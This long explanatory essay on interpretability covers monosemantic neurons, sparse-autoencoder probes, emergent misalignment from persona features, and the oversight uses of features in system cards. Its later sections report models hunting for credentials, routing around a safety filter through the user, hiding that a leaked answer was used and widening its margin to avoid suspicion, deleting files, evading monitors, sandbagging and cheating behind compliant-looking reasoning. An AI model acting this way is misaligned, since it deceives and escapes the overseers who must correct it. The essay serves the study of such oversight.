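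The essay's 90% and OpenAI's 2023 figure of about 1.7% measure different things, although some accounts of the essay set them side by side. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that GPT-4 wrote short explanations of about 307,000 GPT-2 neurons, and the explanations captured over half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 of them. OpenAI's figure counts a neuron only if its explanation predicted how active it was across many tokens, whereas Cammarata counts a pole in his audit if it mainly does one thing. He notes that the share depends on how many weak activations he includes.

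His Titanic neuron, for example, activates strongly on the ship and more weakly on other voyages and steam engines. "The Titanic" is a fair name for its strong activations, but it might not predict half the variance, so the neuron could pass the 2026 standard and fail the 2023 one.

Cammarata also went back to GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project, which allows a closer comparison. Hindustan Times reports that he now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The model hasn't changed, so the whole difference between 1.7% and 70% comes from better tools and a different standard. The further difference between 70% and 90% may come from the newer model or from counting poles instead of neurons.

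### Testing the descriptions

Goodfire published the technical companion on 10 November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The model uses 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6 leads Google's Gemma 4 across agentic coding benchmarks*.

Tigges and colleagues first set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every token, which raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. In a later replication, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) explains that this leaves 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts, plus a shared expert that Tigges and colleagues didn't alter. Most activations therefore hardly affect the prediction for a given token, so it is reasonable to concentrate on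 the strong ones. But the experiment doesn't test whether anyone can understand the 320 that remain. Reading their labels at five seconds each would take 27 minutes for one layer and one token. An SAE with 50 to 150 active features would give a shorter list but would introduce reconstruction error.

Tigges and colleagues studied what neurons do by tracing which earlier neurons drive each one and how later parts of the model use it. They then grouped these patterns into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

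AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test because random text is usually unrelated to the description. For a neuron that activates on text about Colorado, passages about Utah would be harder to rule out than a soup recipe.

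A description can also score high here and be much too broad. Suppose the neuron activates on one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong about 5% of the passages that activate it and 5% of those that don't. Among 100,000 ordinary passages, the judge would pick out 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, but also 4,995 that don't. Only about 2% of the passages it picked would activate the neuron.

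The simulation test is harder because the judge has to predict how strongly the neuron activates on each token. Tigges and colleagues delete the neuron, which makes the model's predictions worse, then replace it with the simulated activations. This undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. If deleting a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that could be undone, a score of 73% would mean undoing about 0.0058, or 58% of the total damage. The test covers only strong activations. It also simulates one neuron inside an otherwise normal model, and errors could build up if thousands of simulated neurons ran together.

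In the last test, the judge used the descriptions to write new text, which activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. That would be hard to do with a wrong description, so the result is good evidence that the descriptions identify what drives a neuron's strongest activations. They could still be incomplete. For example, a description of the Colorado neuron could leave out the tornadoes and still be enough to write text that activates it this strongly.

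### Neurons against learned features

The Goodfire papers make a case for neurons, but whether a dictionary adds anything is a separate question. Shabalin and Piotrowski, both from Anthropic or its fellows programme, addressed it by comparing neurons with transcoder features in 13 open transcoders. Many of the features were near-copies of single neurons, with both the encoder and the decoder pointing in almost the same direction as the neuron's weights. These copies were a minority of each dictionary but made up around half or more of all feature activations in late layers.

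In the Gemma models, the copies' share of late-layer dictionaries rose from 5.9% in the 1B model to 37.1% in the 27B model. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute this rise to the dictionaries staying the same size while the number of neurons grew, so it may not be evidence that larger models have cleaner neurons.

Features that copy single neurons also help explain why separately trained dictionaries share some features. With 32,000 features, 78% of those that reappeared in a second training run were copies of neurons. With a million features, 48% were, so just over half of the shared features were not copies, at least by the cutoff that Shabalin and Piotrowski used.

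| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Preserving the model's predictions | Neurons better, after a trained correction |
| Reconstructing the MLP block's output | Transcoders better |
| Interpretability of the strongest activations | About equal |
| Interpretability over the full range of activations | Transcoders better |
| Finding known concepts with a probe | Neurons equal or better |
| Responding to a specific two-word phrase | Transcoders 75.6%, neurons almost 0% |

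The trained correction is a matrix that adjusts the block's output after all but the strongest neurons are set to zero. Without it, the neurons performed badly. The correction was trained partly to match the model's predictions, while an ordinary transcoder is trained only on reconstruction, so the comparison on predictions may favour neurons. For the two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski checked whether the text that most activates a chosen unit contains the phrase. A mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4, which has many more neurons, scored 20.1%. Having more neurons seems to help with specific concepts, but a dictionary still does much better.

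*Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives a reason not to dismiss superposition. It describes a language model with many neurons, only a few of which are active at once, so each has to specialise. When an ordinary dense MLP learned to imitate this model's MLP, each of its neurons mixed about 150 of the original ones. Dense neurons can therefore be heavily mixed even when a clean description exists. But copying a model with far more neurons may force more mixing than ordinary training does, so this figure may not apply to a model like Qwen3-32B.

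### One meaning, and all the meanings

Reactions to the essay split roughly between enthusiasts at OpenAI and more cautious interpretability researchers. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks Cammarata is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him.

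Whether the "iy" neuron has one meaning or two depends on the definition. Its history explains why it responds to both "iy" and "do it yourself", so they can reasonably be called one family. But even someone who knows that history can't tell from an activation alone whether the model is processing two letters or a home repair, so for that person the neuron has two meanings.

Nanda also objects that understanding some of what neurons do doesn't guarantee a complete picture. In his example, as Hindustan Times reports it, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it activates together with one for socks. The 320 neurons left in a single layer form 51,040 pairs, so nobody could check every combination by hand. SAE features can combine in the same way, so the objection is not a reason to prefer a dictionary. Some researchers are already looking for larger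 units. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), for example, searches for groups of neurons that support recurring behaviours.

In passages that thezvi quotes, Cammarata says that each neuron people explain limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword, so mapping the whole network may be easier than searching for one concept such as deception. He describes as highly speculative the idea that this might be most of what interpretability needs.

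The choice of test data matters too. In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire's results rest on, since people need interpretability most when a model does something new. The writer proposes testing neurons on gibberish, tokens known to make models behave oddly, attempts to get around safeguards, and patterns the model must learn from the prompt. The writer also suggests checking whether an explanation of the model's behaviour is more informative than reading the prompt. A neuron's description could be accurate on ordinary web text and still fail that test.

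### More neurons per token in larger models

Goodfire's sparsity result comes from one model, so it doesn't show what happens as models grow. On 28 November, inneratom-ai published a study of 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The group set the allowed rise in loss at 2.9%, matching Goodfire's, and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token.

The share fell with size in all four families of ordinary, dense models. In Gemma 3 it went from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it had to keep still rose about 20-fold:

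| Family | Sizes | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

For someone who wants to know what a model is doing, the number of neurons to read matters more than their share of the total. Reading 286,000 labels at five seconds each would take almost 400 hours for a single token. Explaining one behaviour would never require all of them, as the 200-neuron circuit for verb agreement shows, but an overseer who wants to rule something out has to check more than one behaviour.

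"LLMs are not already clean" overstates in its title what these measurements can show, because a model could use 286,000 neurons on a token and each could still have a clear meaning. The group plans a separate labelling study to test Cammarata's 90%. The number of neurons used per token also grows more slowly than the number of parameters, which increases 100-fold across the Gemma 3 models. To learn whether SAEs do better, researchers would have to give them the same loss budget and count the active features at each model size.

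Goodfire's own model also looks less sparse when the shared expert is included. Goodfire's rule then keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%, according to inneratom-ai's calculation. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to stay within the budget to 12%.

The group also warns that neurons in mixture-of-experts models can look selective because of how tokens are sorted. A component called the router decides which experts process each token, so if it sent only legal text to one expert, every neuron in that expert would look like a legal neuron. In two such models, the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting. The group hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the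 token, so the result may not apply there.

### What sparse autoencoders would still be for

If most neurons in large models have one describable function, SAEs lose much of their original purpose, which was to separate concepts that neurons mix together. Developers could label a new model's neurons as soon as training ended, without training a dictionary or introducing reconstruction error. They would also avoid the absorption that SAEs introduce, although a neuron could still fail to activate on some examples of its concept. Arora and colleagues add that neurons are available throughout training, so researchers could follow the same units as the model learns.

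Neurons exist only inside MLP blocks, so reading the activation that passes from layer to layer or the output of attention would still take a learned dictionary or something like it. The case for reading neurons directly is also weaker in early layers, where few transcoder features match a single neuron.

Curved concepts are a problem for both approaches, because a neuron that responds to one part of the weekday circle could have a clear label that doesn't describe the circle at all.

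For now, Arora and colleagues want every new dictionary method to be compared with MLP neurons. This is easy to do because the neurons are already part of the model, and it would show how much of a dictionary's success is possible without training one.

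## Have features helped anyone oversee a real model?

Besides looking at neurons, people who oversee a model can read what it writes, search its training data, or train a probe for whatever worries them. These methods are all simpler than training a dictionary, so features are only worth the effort if they reveal something the other methods would miss. A few times, features have helped researchers explain bad behaviour in commercial models. But when people already knew what they wanted to detect, ordinary probes usually did at least as well.

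### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, published a test they had expected to suit SAEs. The task was to detect when a user wants help with something harmful, even if the request includes a jailbreak, text designed to get around a model's safeguards. An ordinary linear probe uses every number in an activation, so it can learn accidental patterns in its training examples. The team hoped a probe limited to a few features would have to rely on relevant concepts, such as danger and violence, and so would handle unfamiliar requests better.

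The probes' training set had 4,046 prompts for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some harmful prompts came with jailbreaks. Other prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. The 3,850 prompts in the final test came from different collections, with new jailbreaks and new innocent tasks.

The team scored each probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The linear probe scored about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single feature could fit even the training examples. Probes with about 20 features fit them and also handled new prompts of the same kind, but did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

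One possible explanation for the gap was that the dictionaries came from Gemma Scope, whose SAEs had not been trained on the model's own replies in conversations. Training them further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. Reconstruction error also contributed, because the SAE discarded some of the information about harmful intent. A linear probe's AUC on the unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.04 to 0.05 when it was applied to the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation.

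Smith and colleagues offer several explanations for the rest. The model may not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few concepts, or it may do so but the dictionary lacks or distorts some of those concepts. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The distinction matters little to an overseer, because a linear probe was nearly perfect and needs no dictionary.

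The team then gave basic research on SAEs lower priority and turned to other work, such as comparing models before and after training and studying models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive. They said their own result wouldn't have been enough to change course, but other groups had found similar problems when using SAEs for probing, for making models forget dangerous knowledge, and, in the AxBench study, for steering. They also speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs. They didn't call the method useless, and Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later.

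### A hundred and thirteen more tasks

Harmful intent might just be a bad fit for SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with five ordinary methods on 113 classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, whether a headline made the front page, and whether a sentence is grammatical. The ordinary methods ranged from logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe, to small neural networks.

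For each task, the researchers picked the method that did best on a separate validation set and recorded its score on the test set. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. They chose methods this way, as someone would have to before seeing the test results, to avoid favoring SAEs by trying many and reporting the best one for each task.

Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on the validation set and 0.89 on the test set, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. Someone choosing by validation score would pick the SAE probe and score 0.02 lower on the test set than with logistic regression. With plenty of balanced data, the SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, and having it available slightly lowered the average score.

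SAEs seemed more likely to help when the data was poor, so the researchers also tried as few as two training examples, classes that made up as little as 5% of the data, and training sets with up to half the labels wrong. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these settings. On eight tasks where the test examples differed from the training examples, such as by being in another language, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

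One of these failures matters for using features as alarms. A feature labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French text, because it wasn't active on the French phrase at all. A user could get past an alarm like this by switching languages, and a reader couldn't tell that from the label.

Earlier work from Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the reason. Their own SAE probes read only the last token of a prompt, while Anthropic's took each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. When they switched to Anthropic's method, SAE probes won on 19.6% of 60 tasks, up from 2.2%. But this comparison was unfair because the ordinary probes still read only the last token. When the researchers gave those probes a good way to use the whole prompt too, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.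 *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team's blog post, describes this as a recurring pattern in which an SAE result looked promising until they tried hard to find a better baseline.

The paper lists some limits. Probing is only a stand-in for general usefulness, and even a dictionary of the model's true features might give probes only a mild advantage. There could also be a better way to build SAE probes, although a fair comparison would require putting the same effort into the alternatives. Newer SAE designs did slightly better than older ones, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

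### Personal data at Rakuten

Features beat ordinary probes in one commercial product. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a 2025 project with Rakuten, a Japanese technology company that wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from users' messages to its AI agents. For privacy reasons Goodfire couldn't train on real messages, so it trained the detector on artificial ones, though the detector had to work on real messages.

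The detector passes each message through Llama 3.1 8B, which runs alongside the main model. An SAE with 32,768 features encodes the activations from a middle layer, and a classifier uses the features to label each token as personal data or not. On real messages, the detector found a larger share of the personal data than any of the probes that used the raw activations. Its accuracy also dropped much less than theirs between artificial messages and real ones.

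This surprised Goodfire, since both studies above had found that SAE probes perform worse on unfamiliar data. Goodfire suggests a few possible reasons. The gap between artificial and real messages may be unusually wide, the dictionary was small for its model, and the task was to label single tokens instead of whole prompts. Many of the messages were also in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support. In a side experiment with only English data, the SAE probes lost their advantage. *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, the notes to a podcast with two Goodfire employees, lists personal data among the tasks where features sometimes do worse than raw activations. So it would be unwise to assume the Rakuten result holds elsewhere without testing it.

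Goodfire also compared its probes with an ordinary text classifier, which it made by fine-tuning DeBERTa, a language model considerably smaller than Llama 3.1 8B, for the task. The classifier matched the SAE probes when a detector had to mark exactly the right tokens, and beat them when finding half of an item was enough. For example, a detector that marks five of the eight tokens in an address fails the first test and passes the second.

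Rakuten still deployed the SAE probes, and Goodfire gives two reasons to prefer them. The first is that once the side model is running, adding another probe takes almost no extra compute and can't affect the existing ones, whereas a fine-tuned classifier would need more training for each new rule. Ordinary probes share this advantage. The second is that people can inspect the features to check that a probe relies on something sensible. Goodfire says the features in this detector were very interpretable, but doesn't report its interpretability results.

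Goodfire's most striking figures are about probes in general. Its detector found personal data about as accurately as a large language model asked to do the task, at between a tenth and a five-hundredth of the cost. A Llama model had an F1 score of 96% with the SAE probe and 51% when Goodfire asked it to find the data directly. Goodfire notes that the cost savings apply to ordinary probes too.

Goodfire calls Rakuten's detector the first known use of SAEs by a business to guard a language model. It is a real use, though the report comes from the company that sold it. But the detector inspects users' messages with a separate model, so Rakuten can't use it to learn what the agents themselves are representing or planning, which is what most people who hope to oversee models with features want to know.

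### Why bad advice made GPT-4o malicious

Features were more useful to researchers at OpenAI, who couldn't explain a behaviour called emergent misalignment. Other researchers had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers in conversations that had nothing to do with code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the OpenAI researchers (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) got the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank.

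They wanted to know what such different training sets had in common, so they compared the model's features before and after fine-tuning, using an SAE with 2.1 million features for one of GPT-4o's middle layers. They worked in four steps:

1. They ran both versions of the model on 44 questions that tend to bring out the bad behaviour, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen.
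2. They took the top 1,000 and steered the original model with each one.
3. They kept the ten that caused the most misbehaviour without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.
4. They read the texts that activate those ten.

The most influential feature, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, is active on speech by morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. It ranked only tenth in the first step, so someone who looked only at the biggest increases could have overlooked its importance. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o malicious, and turning it down suppressed the behaviour in the fine-tuned versions. Most of the other nine relate to sarcasm or fiction.

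This suggests that the model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training data, including nasty ones. Making a nasty character more active would be an easy way for fine-tuning to make bad advice more likely, but it would also make the character's other behaviour more likely.

Part of this could have been learned more easily by reading a model's written reasoning. Wang and colleagues also trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini by rewarding it for wrong answers, and its reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona or names from well-known jailbreaks, such as "AntiGPT". Anyone who read this could have guessed that personas were involved. But the fine-tuned GPT-4o models didn't write out any reasoning, so features were more useful for studying them.

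The features also gave more detail than a single misalignment score would have. The toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors, while a feature for satire did increase them. Models trained on obviously terrible advice gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly bad advice, and their feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active. The researchers say they made progress faster with SAEs than with simpler methods for finding directions. They did not measure this, but their impression carries some weight because they had tried both.

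### An early warning from one feature

The most relevant result for oversight came when Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples. The usual test first detected misalignment when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature was substantially more active when only 5% was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored zero on the main test too, although other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

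A developer could use a signal like this to catch bad training data before the model visibly misbehaves. But the researchers knew which feature to watch because they had already studied badly misaligned models. Once that feature is known, a developer could monitor its direction without the rest of the dictionary. A probe trained on the same misaligned models might give the same warning.

Fine-tuning the misaligned model on correct code, without using any features, brought its misalignment score close to zero after 35 small training steps. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well.

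The researchers call their study a relatively easy audit. They already knew about the misbehaviour, an automatic grader could recognise it, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow, so the responsible features were likely to stand out. When they repeated the first step without the test questions, ranking features on the fine-tuning data alone, the toxic persona feature and the three main sarcasm features still came in the top 100. But they don't know how someone would then tell which features cause misbehaviour without knowing what misbehaviour to look for.

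A year later, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found the same thing in four open models. Bad fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant. Steering with a single feature made normal models misbehave in up to 62% of answers, and steering could bring misaligned models nearly back to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for ones associated with the features that had these effects, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. These stories fit OpenAI's explanation, and the replication in open models shows that the result doesn't depend on one company's private dictionary.

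### Features in system cards

AI companies publish system cards, reports on how they tested a new model. In its 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it experimented with several interpretability methods as practical tools, including SAE features, attribution graphs, and activation oracles, which answer questions about a model's activations. In its 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, it explains in more detail how SAE features contributed.

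Anthropic used an SAE trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the card's methods. Anthropic also used features to check the model's behaviour during training. *Section 4b*, another summary of the card, describes an automated system that sampled transcripts and used features for concepts such as reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating), deception and distress.

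Researchers then examined several incidents. In one, the model searched a running program's memory for passwords or keys that it wasn't supposed to have. The active features included one for unsafe and risky code, one for persisting after failure and one for finding a reward. Anthropic compared the features with the output of an activation verbalizer, a tool that describes activations in plain language. It concluded that both indicated the model had some awareness that its actions might be unsafe, but neither gave clear evidence that it knew they were wrong.

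In another incident, a safety filter stopped the model from putting a dangerous setting in a script. The model agreed that the filter was right, then planned to have the user add the setting later. As it wrote this plan, features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active, although the text mentioned none of these. Someone who saw only the features would probably conclude that the model knew it was doing something wrong, but the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that it considered its workaround legitimate. Anthropic decided that the features fit this explanation too, because they could track that the model was getting around a check but not whether it thought doing so was justified.

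That is a serious limit for oversight, since people usually want to know whether the model means to deceive them. The verbalizer may also have been wrong. Its descriptions are a language model's output, so although agreement between the two methods is reassuring, it is hard to tell which is right when they disagree.

Features were most useful in an incident involving an earlier version of the model. Researchers had told it not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task, but it wrote a search that was too broad and saw the answer. It submitted that answer without saying where it came from, and widened the margin of error so that the result wouldn't look suspicious. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, but features for cheating and for having privileged information became active once the answer appeared. Anthropic takes this to mean that the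 model saw the answer by accident and then deliberately hid how it had got it.

The cover-up was visible in the transcript, where the model wrote that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The features mainly added evidence that the search was an accident, which is hard to get from text. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because absorption or a gap in the dictionary could also explain why no such feature was active.

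### What Anthropic used instead of features

Some of the findings in the Mythos Preview card came from other internal methods. When Anthropic investigated why an earlier version sometimes deleted files or overwrote other people's work without permission, it steered the model with SAE features and with vectors for particular emotions and personality traits. It describes three groups as having reliable effects, and these consist of emotion and trait vectors. Steering toward calm, positive emotions made destructive actions more common, apparently because the model paused to deliberate less often. Steering toward frustration or perfectionism had the opposite effect.

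SAE features could be hard to use for control. Turning up the feature for unsafe and risky code made the model search less for passwords, because it treated the search as dangerous and refused. Turning the feature down also reduced the searching, because the option never came up and the model did the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, a moderate increase made the bad behaviour more likely, while a large one made it less likely. Anthropic thinks these features represent both the forbidden action and the fact that it is bad. An operator who expected turning down "risky code" to make the model safer would be right about the password searches, though for a reason the label doesn't reveal, and could easily be wrong in the other settings.

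Features were also little help in explaining how training had changed the model. Some bad behaviours, such as cheating on tasks, became more common during the later stages of training. Anthropic found it difficult to trace these increases to particular features, partly because the same feature could have different effects at different stages. In some cases it learned more from the simpler method of searching the training data for key phrases or commands from the behaviour.

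Anthropic used ordinary probes and the verbalizer to measure how often Mythos Preview suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. About 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness of being tested, usually unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that a plain-language reader also helped find the training data that made an early version of Opus 4.6 answer English questions in other languages.

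Anthropic still used features in 2026, as one of several methods. Researchers usually read them alongside something else, and for some questions chose another tool. Later cards can be less specific about methods. The summary in *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, cites "interpretability analyses" as showing that Mythos 5 knows when its reckless actions cross a line, but doesn't name a method.

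### Known concepts and unknown ones

One possible reason why features failed at detecting harmful requests but helped to explain GPT-4o's behaviour is that SAEs are good for discovering unknown concepts, even if they are worse than other tools for acting on known ones. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), who include all three researchers behind the theory of atoms, argue this in *Position*. By "unknown", they mean that the user can't name the right concept in advance, though it may turn out to be familiar.

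Probing and steering start with a concept that someone has chosen to detect or promote. Many methods do this well, and Peng and colleagues point out that an SAE starts at a disadvantage in detection because its reconstruction loses information. But an SAE's dictionary, unlike a probe, can help researchers decide what to look for. It gives them a long list of candidates, from which they can pick out the ones associated with whatever they want to explain.

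One example used an SAE to study which news headlines attract the most readers. Researchers selected the features that best predicted engagement, labeled them, and treated each label as a hypothesis, for example that headlines expressing surprise do better. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several alternatives, including asking a language model for ideas, and human raters found them more helpful. In work closer to oversight, researchers used features to study the human ratings that companies train chatbots on, and found that raters often preferred toxic answers.

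An unreliable feature does less harm when researchers use it to find hypotheses than when they use it as an alarm. If a feature gives them the idea that surprise might matter, they can label every headline for surprise directly and check whether the pattern holds, so it doesn't matter much if the feature missed a third of the surprising headlines. An alarm that relied on the same feature would miss a third of the cases it was meant to catch.

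The distinction fits several of the cases above. Nobody trying to explain the effects of insecure code would have thought to train a probe for sarcasm in fiction, whereas DeepMind's researchers could define harmful intent and collect examples of it, so they had what they needed to train a probe. The Rakuten case fits less well, because personal data is a known concept and SAE probes still did better than other probes. Peng and colleagues allow for results like this, since they claim only that SAEs have the advantage in discovery.

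### Does discovery need a dictionary?

A method that takes little work can sometimes lead to discoveries too. When Smith and colleagues looked at which features best separated their harmful and harmless prompts, one of the best detected question marks, because all the harmful prompts were instructions while some of the harmless ones were questions. They corrected this before running the main comparison. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned to detect question marks and done worse on new prompts, so features deserve some credit for the probe's success.

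The researchers doubted that they would have noticed the problem using only linear probes. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws using either features or probes. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, a feature that mostly responds to punctuation could separate the two with an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones more often ended in a space. Kantamneni's team then ran an ordinary probe for the same task over 2.8 million tokens of other text. It was most active on punctuation, which would also have revealed the problem.

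Another feature often disagreed with the labels in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and when the researchers read the sentences, they found that many of the labels were wrong. Logistic regression also picked out wrongly labelled sentences. In both datasets, though, the researchers first noticed the flaw with features and only afterwards showed that a baseline could reveal it, which is easier when you already know the flaw is there. They also point out that a single probe finds only the most relevant broad pattern, while features can separate several. On the sentences with wrong labels, the feature for ungrammatical text was considerably more accurate than logistic regression.

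Features seem to be a convenient way to discover problems, but there is little evidence that they are necessary. Most discovery studies report what was found using features, without having a second group look for the same thing by other means. The headline study did compare SAEs with alternatives, and SAEs did better, but explaining why people click on headlines is very different from finding something hidden in a model.

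Gaps in the dictionary also matter more for oversight than for social science. A sociologist who misses one cause of engagement can still publish the others, but a safety team has failed if it finds harmless explanations for a model's behaviour and misses the dangerous one.

In 2025 Anthropic ran what it called an auditing game. It planted a hidden objective in a model and asked four teams, some of which had SAEs, to find out what was wrong. Smith and colleagues cite the game in the post that announced their move away from SAE research, as an example of the use they are most excited about, investigating mysterious behaviour. The game tests discovery more fairly than the persona study does, because the organisers know the answer and the players don't. To measure what the features contribute, a game would also need to give every team the same access to the model and its training data, but give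 only some teams an SAE. Without that comparison, the SAE might get credit for an answer that a team found by talking to the model or reading its data.

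## What would oversight of more capable models require of these tools?

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it is the simplest way to see what they are doing. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this opportunity "new and fragile", and there are signs that it is shrinking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors on sabotage tasks.

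Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, and OpenAI rates Astra as better aligned than Sol in the same document. The company still concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its reasoning.

Written reasoning can also become uninformative when nobody asks the model to hide anything. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) trained models with rewards that favoured the wrong behaviour, then had another model look for the cheating in their reasoning. The monitor's score is the share of positive cases it catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. The best score was 0.34, compared with 0.25 for tossing a coin. Some models cheated in the answer after writing reasoning that looked compliant or had shrunk to a few empty phrases. Results like these increase the value of reading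 a model's internals, which remains just as difficult.

### What each use requires

A developer auditing a model before release can choose its transcripts and take its time, so it can tolerate a slow tool and some false leads. Gaps in the tool's coverage are a bigger problem. A behaviour that occurs in one conversation in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing in 10,000 test conversations. Reading the model's internals helps most if it reveals a motive even when the behaviour doesn't appear. To do that, the tool has to cover concepts that nobody thought to look for, including the rare ones that dictionaries tend to miss.

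The main difficulty in monitoring a model in use is false alarms. Suppose a product handles 10 million conversations a day, and 100 of them involve serious misbehaviour. A monitor that catches 95% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would raise 95 real alarms and about 500,000 false ones. If people can review 1,000 alarms a day, the monitor can wrongly flag only about one innocent conversation in 11,000.

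False alarms become more likely as a monitor checks more tokens. If it checks 50 tokens and has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each, it will flag 39% of innocent conversations, assuming the errors are independent. Its error rate also has to be measured on conversations like the ones it will monitor, since a rate measured on other text may not apply to them.

Low compute use matters just as much for monitoring, because the tool has to run on everything. Probes already use little enough. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes, which add almost no compute, detected jailbreaks about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that Google uses against misuse in its public Gemini models. They work best when paired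 with a language model prompted to make the same judgement. If the language model wrongly confirmed 1% of the 500,000 false alarms above, 5,000 would be left, still too many for the reviewers.

After an incident, investigators already know which transcript to read. They usually want to know whether the model understood what it was doing and whether it planned to do it. A single wrong interpretation can change the answer, so they need claims they can check individually. They also need the version of the model that misbehaved and a tool that still works on it.

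Using a model's internals to shape its training is the most demanding case. The signal has to take little enough compute to run on every training attempt, and it has to keep measuring the same thing as the model changes. Training may also change the model in any way that produces a better score on the signal, including ways that make the signal less accurate.

### Turning activations into text

Two methods from Anthropic in 2026 try to remove the labelling step by producing words directly. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) compresses an activation and rebuilds it, as an SAE does, but the code in the middle is a passage of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, make its two halves from copies of the model they want to study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a token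 and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only the explanation and tries to recover the activation:

x → explanation → x̂

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

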